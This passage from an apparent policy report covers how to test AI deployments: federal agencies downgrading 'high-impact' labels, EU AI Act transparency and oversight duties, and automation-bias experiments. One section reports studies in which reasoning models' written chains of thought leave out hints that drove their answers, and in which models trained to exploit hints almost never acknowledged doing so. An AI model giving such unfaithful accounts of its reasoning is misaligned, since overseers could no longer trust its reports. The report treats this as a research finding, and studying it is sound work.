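Agencies began relabelling uses well before the deadline. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under the Biden administration's similar rule, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine Justice Department law enforcement uses. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Only eight previously unflagged uses gained the label. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact but then determined they were not.

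Health and Human Services had the government's largest inventory of AI uses and labelled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that none of the four uses the department had flagged a year earlier kept the label. One of the four helped staff with a backlog of forms raising concerns about children who had left the department's care. In 2024 the department wrote that the AI would recommend which forms to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 described a tool that extracts data and checks whether forms are complete, but did not mention priorities.

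The lower label could be fair if the department removed the ranking, but if it only rewrote the description, the risk to the children hasn't changed. The public can't tell which happened, because the published reasons are about two sentences long.

Homeland Security's inventory for January 2026 listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One of the 46 was a generative AI tool that helps immigration officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. The department reasoned that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong place.

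Even when systems were labeled high-impact, the department used them before it had finished testing them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already scoring job applicants with a résumé screener built on GPT-4 while the screener's pre-deployment testing was still in progress.

The department published its next inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that ICE had retired the résumé screener and a system that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. The department also filled in most of the missing safeguard entries and labelled one airport screening tool high-impact. But the border agency downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed. ICE moved a licence-plate reader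 back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries too.

The narrow reading and the late compliance both began before this administration. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had already criticised Homeland Security for reading the earlier "principal basis" standard narrowly. FedScoop reported at the time that OMB had granted the department five short extensions under the earlier rule.

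### The hiring memo

In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies on when hiring tools need the high-impact label. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) lists four kinds of use as generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and interview questions, helping officials evaluate applicants (including screening résumés), checking a file before a job offer, and analysing past hiring in aggregate. Even scoring and ranking candidates can avoid the label, provided an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

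For Kupor, a use can be high-impact even if a human signs the decision, because what matters is whether the AI supplies the justification. Two agencies might use the same résumé screener in different ways. At one, an official reads each application, reaches a conclusion and records the evidence for it. At the other, an official approves the AI's summaries without opening the applications. Only the second agency has a high-impact use. An official who merely restates the AI's reasons for rejecting someone has also let the AI supply the justification.

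This is a better test than asking whether there is a human in the process, but an agency must choose the label before the duty to test applies, and it can learn whether its officials really judge independently only by testing them. The memo partly deals with this by calling for sampling to establish accuracy. Its model form also requires a fresh decision if audits show that the review isn't working as described, though an agency that never audits the review won't discover that it needs one.

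Time pressure makes the problem worse, because an official who reads every application in full saves little time by also reading a summary. Meeting the condition that removes the label therefore also removes much of the summary's benefit. Some agencies may not have the staff to meet it. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts.

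Starr, the personnel office's chief information officer, makes the opposite complaint. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* argues that agencies were "overly cautious" and treated every hiring tool as high-impact. An employee who tries something new risks blame, while others get the benefits. The average federal hire takes 87 days, against a target of 80, and applicants take other jobs while they wait. Fear of blame could lead to needless high-impact labels, but Starr gives no figures for how often it does, and the matched inventories contain four downgrades for every upgrade.

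In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. Anex-Ries and Kupor point out that a high-impact label doesn't prohibit a use. An agency can still use AI in hiring if it accepts the label and applies the seven safeguards.

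### How avoidance weakens a gate

Strict tests give officials a reason to label a use low-impact. An official who labels it high-impact takes on months of work and may have to shut the system down, whereas the low-impact label requires only a short note. This incentive can influence even honest officials, because "principal basis" is vague enough for a busy person to settle on the convenient reading.

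Let *a* be the share of unsafe high-stakes systems that offices label low-stakes, and *c* the share of unsafe systems that the tests catch when offices run them. The gate then stops

(1 − a) × c

of all the unsafe high-stakes systems. With invented figures, if offices mislabel 40 per cent and the tests catch 90 per cent of the rest, the gate stops 54 per cent. Suppose the deployer makes the tests harder, so that they catch 95 per cent, but the extra work pushes mislabelling up to 50 per cent. The gate now stops only 47.5 per cent. Nobody has measured *a* for the federal government, and the downgrades can't supply it, since some of them were surely correct.

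### Checks on the label

A list of categories presumed to be high-impact helps because officials must argue for any exemption. But the federal list covers uses in which AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, the same phrase that agencies use to escape the definition of high-impact. The list also has gaps. Health and Human Services plans to have generative AI do the initial scoring of essays for nursing scholarships, and did not list that use as presumed high-impact. A private deployer could use plainer wording, such as "any tool that reads, sorts, scores or summarises applications".

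Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested to FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The housing office could not dispute the result under that test. The test would also cover a spellchecker used on refusal letters, so a deployer who adopts it needs a quick way to clear trivial uses.

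Written reasons work only if they are public and contain facts. "The output is not a principal basis" just repeats the rule. A useful reason would include facts such as that officials opened the source documents in 97 of 100 sampled cases and changed the AI's suggestion in 12 (invented figures). When the deployer downgrades a use, it should also keep the old safeguard records so that readers can see what changed. Pilots need a written end date and a written maximum number of people, because "limited scale and duration" specifies neither.

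Outside review has the best record here, though that record is a single case. The Small Business Administration was piloting fraud detection for pandemic loans with the software company Palantir. Managers said the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general disagreed and also found the pilot missing from the inventory. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. But the inspector general's advisory appeared in September, eight months after the agency signed the contract. GAO, Congress's auditor, had already found that the agency published its first inventory only in March 2026, although the requirement had been developing since 2020.

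The reviewers in the federal rule are less well placed to catch a wrong label. The independent reviewer examines the impact assessment, which an agency writes only after it has labeled a use high-impact. The chief AI officer can overturn a label of not high-impact, but Vought also tells that officer to promote AI across the agency.

A deployer with no inspector general can still arrange a modest outside review. Every few months, someone with no stake in the projects can take a random sample of the uses labelled low-stakes, watch how staff actually work with the output, and label each use again. If the reviewer gave a higher-stakes label to 6 uses in a hypothetical sample of 40, then roughly 15 per cent of the uses exempted from the tests should have been tested.

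## Testing transparency

A deployer who has labelled a use high-stakes can reasonably start with transparency, because the other tests depend on the documents and records it requires. Transparency covers four separate demands. People affected by a system need to be told that an AI is in use. The deployer needs documentation of the system's data, testing and limits. An auditor needs logs, which are automatic records of what the system did. Both the person who reviews an output and the person it affects need reasons for it.

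Meeting one demand does not satisfy the others. For example, the housing office's sorting tool could keep perfect logs without any applicant knowing it exists. For each demand, the table gives a pass condition, with invented numbers, and a way to pass without meeting the demand in practice.

| Demand | Pass condition | Passing on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | After reading the office's letter, 18 of 20 applicants can say that software helped to sort their application and how to ask a person to look again | The website's terms and conditions mention AI |
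| Documentation | For every task in the description of the use, the deployer can find an error rate on similar cases, the conditions that raise it, and the version tested | The provider sends 100 pages about an older version and its exam scores |
| Logs | An outsider picks 20 old cases and can reconstruct each one from the records | The logs capture every click but omit the model version |
| Reasons | Changing a fact that the reasons rely on usually changes the output, and changing a fact they leave out does not | The system writes a fluent justification for whatever it has decided |

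### Notice

Since August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and other systems that people deal with directly so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. The main exception is for cases where this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the provider must judge whether it is obvious from the standpoint of an average person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, and should read the exception narrowly.

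In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) lists notices that are not enough on their own:

- a disclosure that appears only in terms and conditions, a web address or documentation;
- a watermark that only software can read;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs".

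A plain label next to the input box would be enough, although people stop noticing labels they see too often. An AI agent that writes to a landlord on the office's behalf must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

None of this helps the families who apply for emergency housing, because they never interact with the sorting tool and Article 50(1) doesn't cover systems that work in the background. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, however, Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. A deployer that checked only Article 50 could wrongly conclude that it didn't have to inform the applicants.

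A letter can meet legal requirements even if its readers learn very little from it. The office can test how well people understand the letter by giving it to people like its applicants, including some who read little English, and asking them afterwards what the software did.

### Documentation

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply clear and complete instructions for use. These must describe the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and any foreseeable risks to health, safety or rights. They must also cover human oversight and maintenance, including software updates.

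However, the provider must supply some of the information a deployer needs most only in certain cases. It must report performance for particular groups of people and describe the training and test data only "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The housing office's contract should require this information without those qualifications, because overall accuracy can hide poor results for one group.

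The best evidence on how much developers disclose in practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers large general-purpose models such as LLMs. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that went into each company's main model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices, gathered the information themselves for six of them, and discussed the results with companies.

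The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the test became harder. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies it had not scored before. But part of the decline was real. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent, and AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, no longer gave the figures on computing power and energy that it had disclosed a year earlier.

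A company's total score is a poor guide to whether its documents will help a particular deployer. A housing office has no use for the indicator on water consumption, but it needs to know how the company announces changes to the model, how long it keeps customers' data, and whether outsiders can repeat its tests. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without this information, a deployer can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers. The office can avoid this problem by testing the system on its own past cases, which have never been public.

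Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest. This could mean that customers who insist on documents tend to get them, though the index doesn't test that.

### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database, the records must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. The article does not list specific contents for other high-risk uses. The duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

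A deployer therefore has to write its own list. For the sorting tool, each record should contain:

- the application as the system received it;
- the model version and the standing instructions;
- any other documents the system retrieved;
- the full output;
- what the caseworker then did.

If the record lacks the version and instructions, nobody can tell whether a strange mark came from the application or from a change the office made that week. The office must also store the output itself, because an LLM can answer the same question differently the next time, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks.

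The law firm Taylor Wessing gives six months as the minimum period for keeping logs. That is too short in a hypothetical case where an applicant can still appeal after eight months, so the office should keep the logs for at least as long as anyone can challenge the decision. Longer storage also increases the privacy risk, because the logs contain a lot of personal data.

### Reasons, and what really drove the answer

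Reasons are the hardest of the four to test, because an LLM can write a plausible justification for almost anything. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is useful as a record of how the model reached its answer only if it is *faithful*, meaning it describes what actually drove the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer. Where a hint had influenced the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length isn't a reliable sign of openness. When further training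 led the models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Both of those models are now old. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the rate across all the models was only 53.9 per cent. This matters to the housing office because a file may well contain a colleague's opinion of the case.

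Young also counted keywords in the reasoning and in the final answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, the final answer in only about 28.6 per cent. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Under either explanation, staff who see only the final answer can miss an acknowledgement that appears in the reasoning.

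The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because in earlier work Young found that three automatic ways of judging the same 10,276 answers produced rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. Zaman and Srivastava object to the method itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). A hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning, in which case the written steps may be accurate even if they never mention the hint. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Their experiments used small models, but the logic also applies to large ones.

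It is less comforting to an applicant, though. If the tool marked a family as routine because of a caseworker's casual remark, that remark is the one thing the family would want to dispute, and the reasons could omit it while describing the later steps accurately.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, agree that an explanation needn't mention every computation. They ask that each step matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the steps, that the steps include every critical cause, and that the logic be sound. They also distinguish failures by how useful the reasoning remains. Reasoning that rationalises a hinted answer is actively misleading. When a model makes an error in its written steps and silently corrects it, the answer is right but the stated route to it may be wrong. They consider reasoning that leaves out a shortcut still useful if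 someone validates it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table, but when asked how, it described carrying digits as taught at school.

They also used an LLM to classify 1,000 research papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Deployers may well find the same assumption in sales documents.

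A model's written reasoning is more credible for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, but that a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A current model can probably sort a two-page housing application without writing anything down, which is a reason to doubt the reasoning it writes.

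A deployer also can't learn from the provider whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, but their methods differ.

The housing office can run a version of the hint test without seeing inside the model. It runs each of 200 old applications twice unchanged, to find out how often the mark changes by chance, and then again with an added remark from a caseworker that the case looks routine. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mark changes in 4 cases by chance and in 34 with the remark, and that the stated reasons mention the remark in 12 of those 34. Roughly 30 changes are then due to the remark, and the stated reasons leave it out in at least 18 of them, so the tool fails the test.

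Facts that do appear in the reasons need the opposite check. If the reason given for marking a case urgent is that the family is sleeping in a car, the tester removes that fact and sees whether the mark changes. The mark may stay the same if the family also has a newborn baby and either fact alone would be enough, so the tester should then remove both.

A tool that fails these checks may still be useful, because many people who ask for reasons don't need an account of the model's computation. The caseworker needs to see the passages in the application that support the mark or count against it, and the applicant needs the office's grounds for its decision. According to Taylor Wessing's summary of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that harms someone's health, safety or rights, the deployer must on request explain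 the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The office can do that from its files. Someone investigating why the tool marks one group of applicants as routine more often does need to know what drove the output, but experiments with altered applications are better evidence of that than anything the tool writes about itself.

### What people do with the information

Even accurate information can make people's decisions worse. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to an LLM's explanations and sources. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: explanations tended to make people rely more on the LLM's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies in the output were another cue that it might be unreliable.

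To illustrate the difference, suppose an LLM gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What users see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| A fluent explanation | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 |
| A general warning | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Sources they can check | 74 of 80 | 9 of 20 |

The explanation increases reliance and the warning reduces it, but neither helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. In each of those rows, users accept the same proportion of both. Only the sources widen the gap between the two proportions, because they give users information about the particular answer. A deployer that measures only total reliance will miss this difference. To detect it, the deployer has to deliberately include some wrong answers and count how often users accept right and wrong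 answers separately.

Citing sources helps only if people open them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built an interface that split an LLM's answers into separate claims, matched each one to evidence in the source papers, and flagged claims without support. In their study, 26 researchers edited LLM-written text once with this interface and once with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the LLM less after using the detailed interface, but they changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. Checking was hard work, the display was cluttered and time was short. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a small effect, but it is a reason not to count lower trust as a success.

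Detailed information worked better when people only had to judge the output. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026), learning engineers, who build teaching software, chose between pairs of LLM responses. When a display highlighted where each response broke a set of trustworthiness measures, the engineers agreed more often on the better response and noticed teaching risks they had overlooked. However, learning engineers had helped design the measures, and the engineers' agreement does not show that they chose correctly.

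Telling people that AI was used can also lower their trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. This gives organisations a motive to keep quiet, although trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. The experiments measured trust in the person who disclosed, and a fall in trust may be either a mistake or a sensible correction. An applicant who learns that software sorted the forms, and so asks a person to look again, has used the notice as intended. The office should count a fall in trust against a notice only if it leads people to reject help that would have been good for them.

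### Medicines that nobody fully understands

An objector may ask why good trial results are enough for a drug, while an LLM with an equally good record must also be transparent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still debate how lithium stabilizes mood. Both drugs were accepted because they worked.

The objection is right about the model's inner workings, because strong evidence of good results on similar cases and with similar users can substitute for transparency about them. An LLM that flags possible fractures in X-ray reports for a second look could reasonably pass the transparency test without giving faithful reasons, as long as someone keeps measuring how many fractures it misses.

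But medicines are opaque only in how they work. Patients generally know they are taking one, and the leaflet lists the dose, the side effects and the people who should avoid it. Manufacturers can trace a bad tablet by its batch number, and regulators collect reports of harm. These practices provide notice, documentation and logs, so the comparison supports three of the four demands.

Trial results also stay valid longer for a drug than test results do for an LLM system. Aspirin will be the same compound next year, but changing an LLM system's model or instructions leaves the new version untested. Without documentation, the deployer cannot even tell that the provider has changed the model.

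The comparison fails altogether where a decision settles what someone is entitled to. A tablet works or fails regardless of whether the patient deserves treatment, but a housing office that turns a family away is applying rules to them, and they can't contest the result without knowing the grounds. Caseworkers also rationalise, and nobody can observe their reasoning directly, which is why an appeal examines the stated grounds and the evidence for them instead of the caseworker's state of mind. The office can treat an LLM's output in the same way, provided a caseworker has checked the grounds against the application and is prepared to defend them.

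## Testing human oversight

Human oversight is a person's real ability to notice, correct, override or stop what a system does. An office can assign a reviewer to every case and still have very little oversight. A caseworker can defend the grounds for a refusal only after checking them, and a signature on the file is weak evidence that anyone did.

### Arrangements and conditions

*Approval before each action* means that nothing takes effect until a person agrees to it. The housing office could require a caseworker to confirm each "urgent" or "routine" mark before the application joins the queue. This can catch an error before it hurts anyone. However, it takes the most staff time, and someone who has approved 200 good outputs in a row may well stop reading them.

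Under *review of a sample*, the system acts alone and a person examines some of the cases later. The reviewer might discover that the system often marks families with poor English as routine. This doesn't help most of the families already affected, because nobody reads their files.

Under the *power to stop*, a person watches the whole system and can halt it. This is suited to sudden, visible failures, such as an AI agent sending the same letter to 3,000 tenants, but is of little use against errors that look like ordinary work.

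DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard from the German standards institute, groups the measures slightly differently, into review after the fact, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on overloaded overseers and on systems where intervening in real time is technically infeasible.

Under any of these arrangements, the overseer needs five things in order to disagree with the system.

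| Condition | How the housing office could lack it | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Caseworkers see the LLM's summary but not the application | Hide the LLM's output and see whether they can still decide |
| Skill | New staff don't know which facts make a case urgent | Have them sort 20 old cases without AI |
| Time | They must confirm 40 marks before lunch | Time a careful check and compare |
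| Authority | Changing a mark needs a manager's signature | Count the steps an override takes |
| Motive | Staff must explain every override but no approvals | Find out what happens to people who override often |

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the Act's rule on oversight, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

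- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of their own automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

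The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's part in oversight. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it may present a risk. Together the two articles cover information, skill and authority fairly well. They cover time only if "support" includes it, and neither covers motive.

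As with the US federal rule, neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A deployer can therefore produce paperwork that shows very little about whether its oversight works. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

The wording on automation bias is especially weak, since a person can be aware of the bias and still be swayed by it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require evidence that oversight works. The draft standard partly addresses this, with separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. But it is still a draft, and DIN was taking public comments on it until 7 October 2026.

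Deployers have time to prepare. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in the Act's Annex I, which covers products under EU safety law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

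### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argues roughly as follows:

1. The policies allow agencies to use faulty or controversial algorithms provided that a person oversees them.
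2. The evidence suggests that people can't do the overseeing the policies expect.
3. So the algorithms remain about as dangerous as they were without oversight.
4. But the policies give everyone a "false sense of security", and they let vendors and agencies pass the blame to front-line staff.

One of Green's examples is the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because judges still made the decision. In another, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition match, and the department blamed poor detective work.

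The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is too strong as a general claim. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and people who took over from self-driving cars in time. The same article describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Oversight works only in some settings, and nobody can tell which ones from the policy document.

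This weaker premise is enough for Green's practical proposal. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only where they have been proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

### Doctors with flawed advice

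*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included critical evaluation of its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the doctors, while the other half received error-free suggestions. Three assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

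Doctors who received sound advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent of cases with flawed advice.

Those averages understate the problem because they include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If both groups did equally well on these, doctors in the group given flawed advice made the correct first choice in only about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. Some of them may have avoided an error because they never saw it, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

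The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap attributed to "automation bias" could come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. Either way, the result is discouraging for a hospital that plans to rely on doctors to catch an LLM's errors, because training and awareness did not prevent a large drop when the advice was wrong.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy for automation bias. In the trial, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each suggestion. The researchers derived the ratings and colours from three LLMs of different families.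 The doctors who saw this information scored significantly higher than those who saw only the suggestions.

The warning is promising and inexpensive. But much of the error detection had shifted to three other models, and it may have been easy because researchers had inserted the errors. When several models make the same natural mistake, the light will probably stay green. The trial also combined two cues, so a hospital can't tell whether it needs both.

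### Overseers who overrule the wrong things

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis because it may be visible only across many decisions. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether professionals would correct discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

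The applicants were 528 members of the public. Each had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of applicants, chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two small statistical models, not an LLM. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

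The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. When they decided alone, they favoured women over men. This bias disappeared with the fair model and became a bias against women with the generic model. The generic model also produced discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals often overrode the model's advice. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The discriminatory advice still influenced the professionals' choices, which should worry any office that cites a high override rate as proof of good oversight.

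Interviews with 13 participants suggest why. Participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025) presented the findings and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### When a person improves the result

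How much a person adds depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 1,955 results and includes newer generative AI, but only 171 of them allow a comparison with the AI working alone.

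Both use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative figure means the person and the AI together did worse.

| Person with AI, compared with | Source | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person alone | *AutoAnalysis* | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
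| The better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two alone | *AutoAnalysis* | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| The person alone, where the person was better | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually do better with an AI's help, but the two together often do worse than a good AI alone. One study in the earlier collection gave similar participants three tasks, each with an equally accurate AI. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the corresponding figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

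*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the loss was fading. *AutoAnalysis* found the loss again, though results varied widely between studies. There are exceptions among LLMs too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The study links success to drawing useful answers out of the model and checking them for errors rather than passively adopting them.

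A reviewer has less to improve when the model is stronger than GPT-4o. As LLMs get better, more deployments will probably fall in the last row of the table, where human involvement lowers the average.

However, a lower average alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep the reviewer, because these measures generally count how often answers are right. A reviewer who introduces errors in a few easy cases may still be worth having if she catches a dose that would have killed someone. The hospital has to test its own staff to find out whether they catch such errors.

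### Planting errors

The most direct measurement is to put known errors in front of reviewers and count how many they catch.

1. Collect real errors that the system has made on similar cases, from mild to severe. Include omissions, which are easy to miss because nothing on the screen looks wrong.
2. Mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work at close to the natural rate. If the system errs in 4 per cent of cases, 60 planted errors need about 1,500 cases. In the doctors' trials half the suggestions were wrong, which may have kept people unusually alert.
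3. Tell reviewers that the office runs such tests, but not when. Keep the correct output aside and restore it straight after the review, so that no family waits longer because of a test.
4. Record both the errors that reviewers correct and the correct outputs that they change for the worse.
5. Give other reviewers the same cases without the LLM's output. If they do much better on the cases with planted errors, automation bias is the likely culprit. If they do just as badly, look at skill or information.

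The office should also compare the results with those of the LLM alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sets out a statistical method for comparing a person alone, an AI alone, and a person with an AI.

Suppose the housing office's reviewers catch 21 of 60 planted errors (all figures in this example are invented). That is 35%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 48%. If only four or five people did the reviewing, the real uncertainty is larger, because one careless reviewer can affect a quarter of the results.

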